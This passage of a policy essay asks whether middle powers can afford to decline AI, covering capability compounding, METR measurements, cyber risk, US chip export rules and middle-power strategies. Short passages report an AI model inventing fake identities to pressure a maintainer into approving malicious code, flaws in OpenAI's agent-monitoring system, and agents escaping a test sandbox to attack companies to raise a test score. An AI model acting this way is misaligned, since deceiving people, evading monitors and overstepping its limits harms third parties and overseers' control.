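where *a* is a positive constant and *k* measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. Let the leader start at 4 and the follower at 1, and suppose that neither can copy the other.

If *k* is 0, both grow by the same percentage each year and the leader stays four times as capable. If *k* is 1, the leader goes from 4 to 20 while the follower goes from 1 to 1.25, so the ratio rises from 4 to 16. If *k* is −½, because each advance makes the next one harder to find, the ratio shrinks, and the leader is at 100 when the follower reaches 81. The ratio grows only when *k* is greater than zero, and even then the follower could close the gap by copying the leader.

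Nobody has measured *k* directly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it would take to double overall progress. Overall capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments that need computing power. If these two inputs matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes roughly four to nine times as much labour.

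New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the boost from AI must keep increasing just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that the boost is now about tenfold, and staff at Anthropic informally report about twelvefold. The need for an ever larger boost is a reason to doubt that *k* is above zero, but Cotra thinks better models could supply the extra labour fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. A simple extrapolation on that basis leads to superintelligence within a year.

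A lead in AI can also compound even if AI does not improve itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two rival economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different values for the unknown quantities. In some, imitation and slow investment eroded the lead. In others, the feedback passed a threshold and even a modest lead grew into lasting dominance.

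The follower in these simulations gained much more by responding while the gap was small. A late response did little against AI that was already accelerating its own development, but could still delay or prevent dominance that came from accumulated experience and capital. These results suggest a risk for a state that declines AI in its economy, since it gives up the experience and profits as well as the technology. However, Sytsma assumes that the AI can replace human workers perfectly, that companies can deploy it reliably and that nobody loses control of it, all of which favour early adopters.

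The compounding argument is also a weaker reason for a middle power to adopt AI than it first appears. If one superpower gains the power to overrule everybody, a middle power that has used AI for ten years is about as helpless as one that has refused it, so a state loses little by declining in that case. Adoption matters most when rivals are stronger but not overwhelming. In Milner and Solstad's model, likewise, extra technology helps only against rivals that a state could already nearly resist.

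### What an eight-month lag amounts to

Suppose the capability of the leading models doubles every *d* months and a state is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>. With a lag of eight months, the factor is 2 if capability doubles every eight months and 4 if it doubles every four.

| Lag | Doubling every eight months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
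| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 8 months | 2 | 4 |
| 24 months | 8 | 64 |

If a state's lag in months stays the same, halving the time AI capability takes to double squares the factor by which its rivals' capability exceeds its own. The state can therefore fall further behind in capability without falling more months behind.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figures for *d*. It rates tasks by how long they take people and then finds the longest ones a model can complete. *METR Time Horizons* reported METR's earlier estimate that this length doubled every seven months. It put the later pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

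Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model in October was six to seven months behind in hacking, which can serve as a value for *L*. A state relying on that model would be behind by a factor of about 3 if the doubling time is four months, or slightly under 2 if it is seven months. These factors are only a rough guide because the two sets of tests measure different things.

### Why a capability gap is not a power gap

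A factor of 4 in METR's measure means that the leader's model can complete tasks four times as long, not that the leader's army is four times as strong. A state whose model can handle four-hour tasks can often split a sixteen-hour job into parts and have people check each one, which is slower but may be good enough.

Military strength also depends on ammunition, fuel, trained soldiers and factories, so it may grow much more slowly than AI capability. If it grew with the fifth root of AI capability, for instance, a fourfold lead in AI would make an army only 32% stronger. The true relationship is unknown and certainly differs between tasks. For example, AI could help an artillery battery a lot if the battery cannot find its targets, but it adds little once the shells have run out.

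A defender may also need only enough strength to make an attack do the attacker more harm than good. A state whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike can deter a rival with much better AI. But if AI let the rival find every missile launcher and submarine, a small lead in AI could matter more than the formula suggests.

The number of months between two models can also understate the gap between two states. A state with a model as good as its rival's but a tenth of the computing power can run only about a tenth as many copies. Leading companies run their models on a scale that few other organizations can afford.

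Results on tests also overstate how much work AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from test scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasts overestimated the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time by a factor of 33 for OpenAI's real work and 41 for Google's. If tests overstate every model's ability by the same factor, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same, but the leader's advantage is less useful in practice, so a state that does without it gives up less.

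### Whether AI research is accelerating

The most direct evidence for a compounding lead comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Their estimate on an index of test results was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

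METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look too large. Other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

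Outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. Late adopters would normally close the gap by copying, which is harder when methods stay secret.

Secrecy also makes it hard for a government to know how far behind it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A state that compares itself only with released models will therefore underestimate its lag.

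By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly accelerated its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

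Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). DeepMind's position may have changed, or the two statements may describe different things. AI could well help make better models without raising the overall rate of progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas got harder to find.

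AI is still weak at parts of research where answers can't be checked automatically. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests to include more open-ended work, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar trial at Epoch AI, which gave six models eleven tasks from its own work and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff. These weaknesses could keep *k* low by leaving people to choose what to study. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

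AI research has probably sped up in at least one leading company, but it is much less certain that each improvement will make the next one come faster. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* treats this as an open question, with scenarios in which automated research speeds up progress and others in which progress levels off.

### Slow returns in business

Ordinary companies have changed much more slowly than the AI laboratories. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not risen since the previous survey. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it.

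This is what Ding and Dafoe would expect early in the spread of a general-purpose technology. It suggests that a state whose offices and factories adopt AI a few years late has not yet lost much prosperity. But the figures come from companies that use today's models alongside human staff, so they would be a poor guide if AI became able to do whole jobs.

Both accounts could be right. Progress could accelerate inside a few laboratories while most of the economy takes decades to adjust. A late adopter would then lose little at first in most fields, but would be vulnerable in any field where a small group with the best model can act without waiting for anyone else to change.

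### Cyber attack

A state that keeps AI out of its own ministries still cannot stop others from using AI to hack its computers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models, and had them use it to secure their software.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, which means working out how to break in through it. The review found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

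By mid-November, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, roughly double the previous year's number. The increase is partly good news, because these flaws were already in the software and had to be found before anyone could repair them.

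AI has found software flaws faster than people have fixed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. An attacker with a similar model may also find a flaw before it is fixed.

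A state that declines AI still gets some of the benefit of other people's defensive work. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and credits language models for the volume. Every customer can install the fixes, including governments that use no AI. But they have to install them quickly, because attackers can study an update to learn which flaw it repairs.

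Software that a state wrote for itself is a bigger problem, because no foreign company is likely to search an old tax system or the controls of a national power grid for flaws, but a hostile intelligence service has good reason to. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, the restrictions on a model like Mythos Preview give defenders about half a year before criminals and poorer states have one that is equally good at it. A government without staff who can use AI for defence will gain little from that time.

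Adopting AI late would probably harm a state's prosperity and its freedom from coercion more than its survival. When hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. AI could make such attacks cheaper and more frequent, and a rival could threaten to repeat them until a government gave in. Manual controls and offline backups would help even a state that refused AI. But such a state would probably find it hardest to give up using AI to search its own software for flaws, which it can do without letting AI make decisions about its citizens or its weapons.

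### What early adopters pay

Adopting early also has drawbacks. Some equipment becomes obsolete before it has justified its price, as the wooden warships of China's Jiangnan Arsenal did. An army that designs its command system around one AI model in 2026 may have to rebuild that system within a year or two.

Haste can also kill people. In 1870 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Captain*, a turret ship that had strong support in Parliament and the press, although the navy's chief constructor doubted its stability. It capsized in a gale that September, and nearly 500 men died. Britain had the world's largest navy and could absorb the loss. A small state that built its defences around an unreliable system might not recover if that system failed.

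AI models can fail in ways that are harder to foresee than those of a badly balanced ship. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the British tests that went wrong in July 2026, the model Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. It also describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found flaws in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected the system in use. A ministry with a handful of specialists will probably miss more such flaws than a leading developer does.

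Civilian mistakes can be just as serious. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over this in January 2021. The software was only partly to blame, since the law made parents repay whole benefits over small errors. But the software helped officials apply that harsh policy to many more families.

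In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is a reason for caution about the most advanced systems, because a foreign government that adopts the newest models at once is relying on a judgement it cannot check, and even the developer and its reviewers interpret the warning signs differently.

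A slow adopter can let others make the first mistakes. This helps most in civilian fields such as medicine and tax, where failures tend to become public and a delay of a year or two seldom endangers the state. It helps less in war, because armies hide their failures and a state may not learn that a rival's system works until the rival uses it.

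## How access to AI is granted, withheld and made conditional

A state that waits for others to make the first mistakes with AI is relying on someone being willing to sell it the technology later. Almost no state can build all of the technology alone, so most are choosing how to depend on foreign suppliers, including whose chips, data centres and models to use, for what purposes, and how easily a supplier could cut them off. In the nineteenth century, stronger states often coerced weaker ones by forcing them to open their ports. A supplier can also coerce a customer by withholding something it has come to need. The arms embargo of 1935 hurt Ethiopia in a similar way, although Britain and France were not trying to extract concessions from it.

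A state that has declined AI has no access for a supplier to cut off. But it gives up from the start the benefits that a dependent state would lose only if its supplier carried out a threat to cut off access.

### Who can cut each link

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest circuits. A developer trains a model on these chips in data centres. The developer either lets customers use the model over the internet or makes it open-weight by publishing its weights, the numbers that training produced. Customers later want updates, including newer models and fixes for security flaws.

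| Link | Who can cut it | What keeps working afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The United States through export licences; Taiwan and the Netherlands further up the chain | Chips already installed, until they fail or fall behind |
| Foreign data centres | The operator, its home government or the host government | Nothing that ran only there |
| Closed models | The developer, or its government | Nothing, unless the customer has a substitute |
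| Open-weight models | Nobody, once a customer has a copy and chips to run it on | The copy |
| Updates | The developer | The old version, with its flaws |

The links differ in how quickly cutting them takes effect. A developer can close an account within minutes, but a chip embargo works slowly. If rivals double their computing power every year, a state that can buy no more chips will have half its former computing power relative to theirs after one year and an eighth after three.

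Companies have already cut off customers. OpenAI blocked China from its programming interface in July 2024. A year later Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had sanctioned the refiner. India had not joined those sanctions. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

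China can also restrict chip supplies. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and some carmakers had to reduce production. In November, after talks with Beijing, the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control. The Netherlands is a rich middle power and home to ASML, which makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, yet it backed down within two months. The dispute did not involve AI chips.

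### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still legally rent the same chips abroad, including Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

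A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. In the same announcement, BIS commits the United States to promoting American technology around the world.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule on remote access to advanced chips. Anyone who exports or transfers these chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, and data centres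 that take on such customers only after the chips have arrived.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 of them. If they ran at 40% of full speed, they would together perform

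760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

operations a second, or nearly 10²⁵ a year. They would take about ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold for a frontier model.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, which would help them serve customers but not train a very large model.

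A data centre that already provides more than the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot take back chips it has let a foreign company buy, so it threatens to restrict later shipments.

The rule also affects countries that have no dispute with the United States. It requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that chips sent there might end up in China. Exports to qualifying American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can, which makes it harder for Malaysia to have AI under its own control than to rent it from Americans.

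### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers have also trained their own models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use.

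In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a method known as distillation. A developer can reuse such a collection without going back to the American model. But a distilled model does not gain all the abilities of the original model, and its developer still needs chips. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

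Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. American officials told Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026 that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitment.

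An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

Recent delays give some support to Washington. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, in November but had not done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Yet that same week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, engineering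 also matters a good deal.

Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moving to yearly releases would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six. Its average lag behind the frontier would therefore grow by three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. The forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete cut-off, which has not happened.

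These delays matter to every state that sees Chinese open-weight models as its fallback if the United States denies it access to AI. The next version of those models depends partly on whether Chinese companies can still rent American chips and learn from American models.

### Inducements, conditions and threats

Governments can also press other countries to adopt AI. They may offer a country something extra if it adopts AI, attach conditions to something the country already wants to buy, or threaten to leave it worse off than it is now.

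The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is mainly an inducement. Companies put together packages of chips, models, security measures and applications, and the government helps them find customers and financing abroad. The Trump administration now often calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office as the main national gateway for exporting it. By July 2026 the programme had received 78 applications, three times what officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The applicants are sellers, so this figure reflects how keen American companies are to export, not how many countries want to buy. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages and announced that companies could apply from the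 30th for help with particular sales, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) notes that this help is conditional.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme as a tool of statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. If many of the deals would happen without the programme, it now puts little extra pressure on anyone. The reform they propose would probably put more pressure on a country that hesitates.

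In December 2025 the US State Department started Pax Silica, a partnership meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. In August 2026 it added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Membership does not guarantee access. Singapore took part in Pax Silica's first summit, and eleven months later the United States put it on the list of countries that need chip licences.

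In November 2026, the United States and Qatar made a deal that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips to Qatar, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A government that can approve such a sale can also demand something in return, such as security checks or investment.

Whether a condition amounts to a threat depends partly on what the buyer had before. Malaysian companies that could buy chips without a licence in October 2026 now need one. If Washington grants the licence only on certain terms, it is making those companies meet conditions to regain access it has just taken away.

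In August 2025, President Trump publicly threatened countries with higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American technology and chips if they kept digital taxes, legislation or regulations that he considered discriminatory. Canada had already dropped its digital services tax in June, two days after he broke off trade talks over it. He was targeting rules that burden American companies, not demanding that anyone use AI. But a country that declines AI by law, for instance by banning American models from its hospitals, might fall under such a threat, and is more exposed than one whose hospitals simply don't buy the models.

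China mostly uses inducement, since its companies give away capable models. It can also make threats, as it did over Nexperia, and its strongest leverage is its control over rare earths and other minerals. The United States had signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals by July 2026, partly to weaken that control.

### Leicht's three worlds

A middle power's freedom depends on what the United States and China want from AI. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, by the policy writer Leicht (2025), describes three possible worlds.

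In a securitized world, both superpowers treat frontier AI as a weapon and share it only with partners they trust. A middle power has to choose a patron, make itself indispensable to the patron's supply chain, and prove that it can guard chips and model weights against theft and smuggling. A country that offers neither supply-chain value nor security gets only outdated models. This is the most dangerous world in which to decline AI and later change course, because the state would have spent years without building trust or making itself useful to a patron.

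In a mercantilist world, AI is more like oil, and both superpowers want to sell as much of it as possible. A middle power mainly needs money to buy AI, and it can earn that money from minerals, data, manufacturing or a place in the supply chain. It can also deal with both superpowers. Slow adoption is safest in this world, because the technology will still be for sale later.

In a world where the United States and China follow clashing doctrines, the United States guards its lead while China, unable to catch up, sells its models cheaply or gives them away. Middle powers must choose between expensive access to the best models and easy access to slightly worse ones. Choosing the cheaper models could be a serious mistake if the guarded ones later turned out to be essential for security.

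Leicht expects the superpowers to guard AI more closely if its military uses outweigh its economic ones, if the gap between the best models and freely available ones widens, and if the chips that the United States controls remain scarce.

American policy at the end of 2026 combines all of these approaches. The rule on rented chips fits a securitized world, and the export programme fits a mercantilist one. The deal with Qatar fits a mixed strategy that Leicht also describes, in which a superpower uses access to AI to build alliances. A middle power therefore can't be sure that AI will still be for sale when it decides to buy. A developer may also hold back a model for its own reasons, as Anthropic did when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations.

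### Control, leverage or ambiguity

Several writers have proposed ways for middle powers to manage their dependence on others for AI, but they disagree about whether these states should accept it, use it to bargain, or avoid taking sides.

In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues for "sovereign AI", a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. It considers some dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable and recommends four ways to gain more control.

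A country can specialize in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has done with ASML. It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project. This gets the country good models quickly but leaves it few alternatives if the superpower's priorities change. A group of countries can share the costs of computing power and bargain together, as the European Union is trying to do, although its members still rely heavily on American clouds. A country can also hedge by using several suppliers. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American clouds but develops Japanese-language models for its government.

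Hedging between AI providers resembles Meiji Japan's use of rival suppliers. But a ministry that has adapted its records and procedures to one company's model may need years to switch, and using American and Chinese systems side by side may make both governments suspicious.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published a more ambitious plan. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States could then dominate the world economy. The plan recommends that middle powers help the United States against China and insist in return on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies. To strengthen their position, it says they should host data centres, invest in the leading developers and use a lot of AI, so that cutting them off becomes expensive. If the United States refuses, they should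 be willing to turn to China and sell it chips and chipmaking machines.

Forethought hopes that if the plan secures access to AI, that access alone may keep middle powers prosperous. AI creates value in combination with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. The makers of earlier general-purpose technologies often kept only a small part of the value they created. A state that declined to use AI in its economy would give up its share of the value from AI.

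Heavy use gives a customer less leverage than the plan suggests. A country that provides 2% of a developer's revenue can take away only that 2% by leaving, but the developer may be able to halt the country's tax office by cutting off access. A group of countries that together provided 40% would have much more leverage.

The threat to turn to China is also hard to make believable, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China. Chinese developers' shortage of chips weakens the threat by making Chinese models a poorer substitute. But it also makes Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips more valuable to China, so losing them to China would be worse for the United States.

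Forethought's plan includes two further safeguards that the allies could seek later. They could demand a means of destroying American data centres if the United States broke the deal, and they could insist that any American superintelligence refuse to help attack or subjugate them. Forethought concedes that the second safeguard would bind the United States only if it permanently handed over political and military power to AI, which Americans might well consider insane. The plan also ties a country's future to one superpower, so it shares some of the risks of the "Vassal's Wager".

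By contrast, Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that some middle powers gain by staying ambiguous. Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states" because they have technical ability and close ties to both superpowers. Even an AI model's developers do not fully understand how it works, and neither superpower can reliably check the other's claims about its systems, so governments must rely on tests, audits and certificates. A swing state that both sides trust can provide these and help to write the rules. It can also delay commitments until it sees whose technology and standards win, and side with one superpower on only some questions.

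This kind of delay would suit a slow adopter, but auditing AI takes experts, and such a country may not have them. Singapore's experience also shows a limit. Its ties to both superpowers should make it a good intermediary, but they also make it a likely route for smuggled chips, and the United States responded by requiring a licence. Ambiguity seems to work better when negotiating standards than when buying chips, because the chip supplier wants proof of loyalty.

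### What governments have done

Middle powers have regulated AI far more than they have refused it. Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions' rules for general-purpose AI up to July 2026 in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had rules in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the European Union had a binding rule requiring developers to test their models.

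The bans are the most direct evidence of whether states decline AI. They restrict what people do with AI nearly four times as often as they restrict what a model can do. The European Union, for example, has banned social scoring and the mass collection of facial images from the internet since February 2025. These governments refuse particular uses rather than the technology itself, which is a mild form of selective adoption. The study leaves out defence, where many rules are secret, so it can't show whether armies are as willing to adopt AI as civilian ministries. It also covers rules about risk, so a government that simply bought no AI would not stand out.

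No national government appears to have refused frontier AI outright, but several have refused a particular supplier. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI made changes, and acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices soon afterwards. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to have. They did this to support Chinese chipmakers and reduce dependence on American chips while China continued to pursue AI.

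Even North Korea uses advanced AI, although it keeps its people off the global internet and American developers do not serve it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its model Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities.

No state has refused advanced AI outright, so no country's experience yet shows what happens to a state that goes without it. That doesn't prove a refusal would fail, since capable general-purpose models are only a few years old and a government can put off a decision without announcing a refusal.

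### A selective adopter: Switzerland

Switzerland shows what a cautious state can keep. In September 2025 two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about

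6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, a sixteenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. The computer they used is in Switzerland and has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

No foreign government or company can switch off Apertus, a Swiss language model, because the weights, the chips and the people who built it are all in Switzerland. Swiss hospitals or courts could use it for translation and summaries even during a complete embargo, though it is much weaker than the best American or Chinese models.

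In other areas, Switzerland has accepted dependence on foreign suppliers. Federal offices use Microsoft's office software, which Microsoft could suspend, as it did with Nayara, either by its own choice or on American orders. The government limits the damage by keeping classified documents out of Microsoft's cloud. Swiss officials are similarly cautious about Palantir, so the army may have to do without some of the best software for analysing intelligence.

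The United States also controls the supply of new chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given eighteen close allies almost unlimited access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. Switzerland was not among the eighteen. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, but a later government could bring back something similar. Apertus would still run if that happened, but its successors might have to rely on ageing chips.

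Switzerland's own model does not protect it from other kinds of pressure. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods. In November it agreed to lower the rate to 15%, in a deal that included a promise that Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in America.

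## Whether states can hold back together

Switzerland could keep its own language model running through an embargo, but it can't stop an American or Chinese company from building a dangerous one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test system and attacked other companies over the internet, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. They could just as easily have attacked a government that used no AI.

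A state that stops alone falls behind and hardly reduces the danger, because everyone else continues. If its rivals stop too, the danger falls and the state keeps its relative position. Even the United States couldn't achieve much alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both superpowers would give perhaps a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up.

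### A race between two states

A simple game shows when two states would hold back. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. Each state chooses whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains *V* and the other loses *L*. Racing may also cause a catastrophe in which each state loses *K*, regardless of which state caused it. The probability of catastrophe is *q* if one state races and *p* if both do. *p* is higher because either of two projects could fail, and each has a reason to skimp on safety.

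If both states race, each expects −*pK*. If only one races, it expects *V* − *qK* and the other expects −*L* − *qK*. Let *K* be 100, *V* be 10 and *L* be 20.

| Choices | Lower risk (*q* = 5%, *p* = 15%) | Higher risk (*q* = 20%, *p* = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone | Racer 5, other −25 | Racer −10, other −40 |
| Both race | −15 each | −30 each |

At the lower risk, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does. It gives 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −15 instead of −25 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get −15, although each would get 0 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back has little value here unless something punishes the state that breaks it.

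At the higher risk, racing alone gives −10, which is worse than holding back together. But if the rival races, racing is better than holding back, because −30 is better than −40. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on assurance, or how confident each state is that the other will hold back. Let *c* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back gives −40(1 − *c*) on average, and racing gives −10*c* − 30(1 − *c*). The two are equal when *c* is 0.5, so a state does better on average by holding back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

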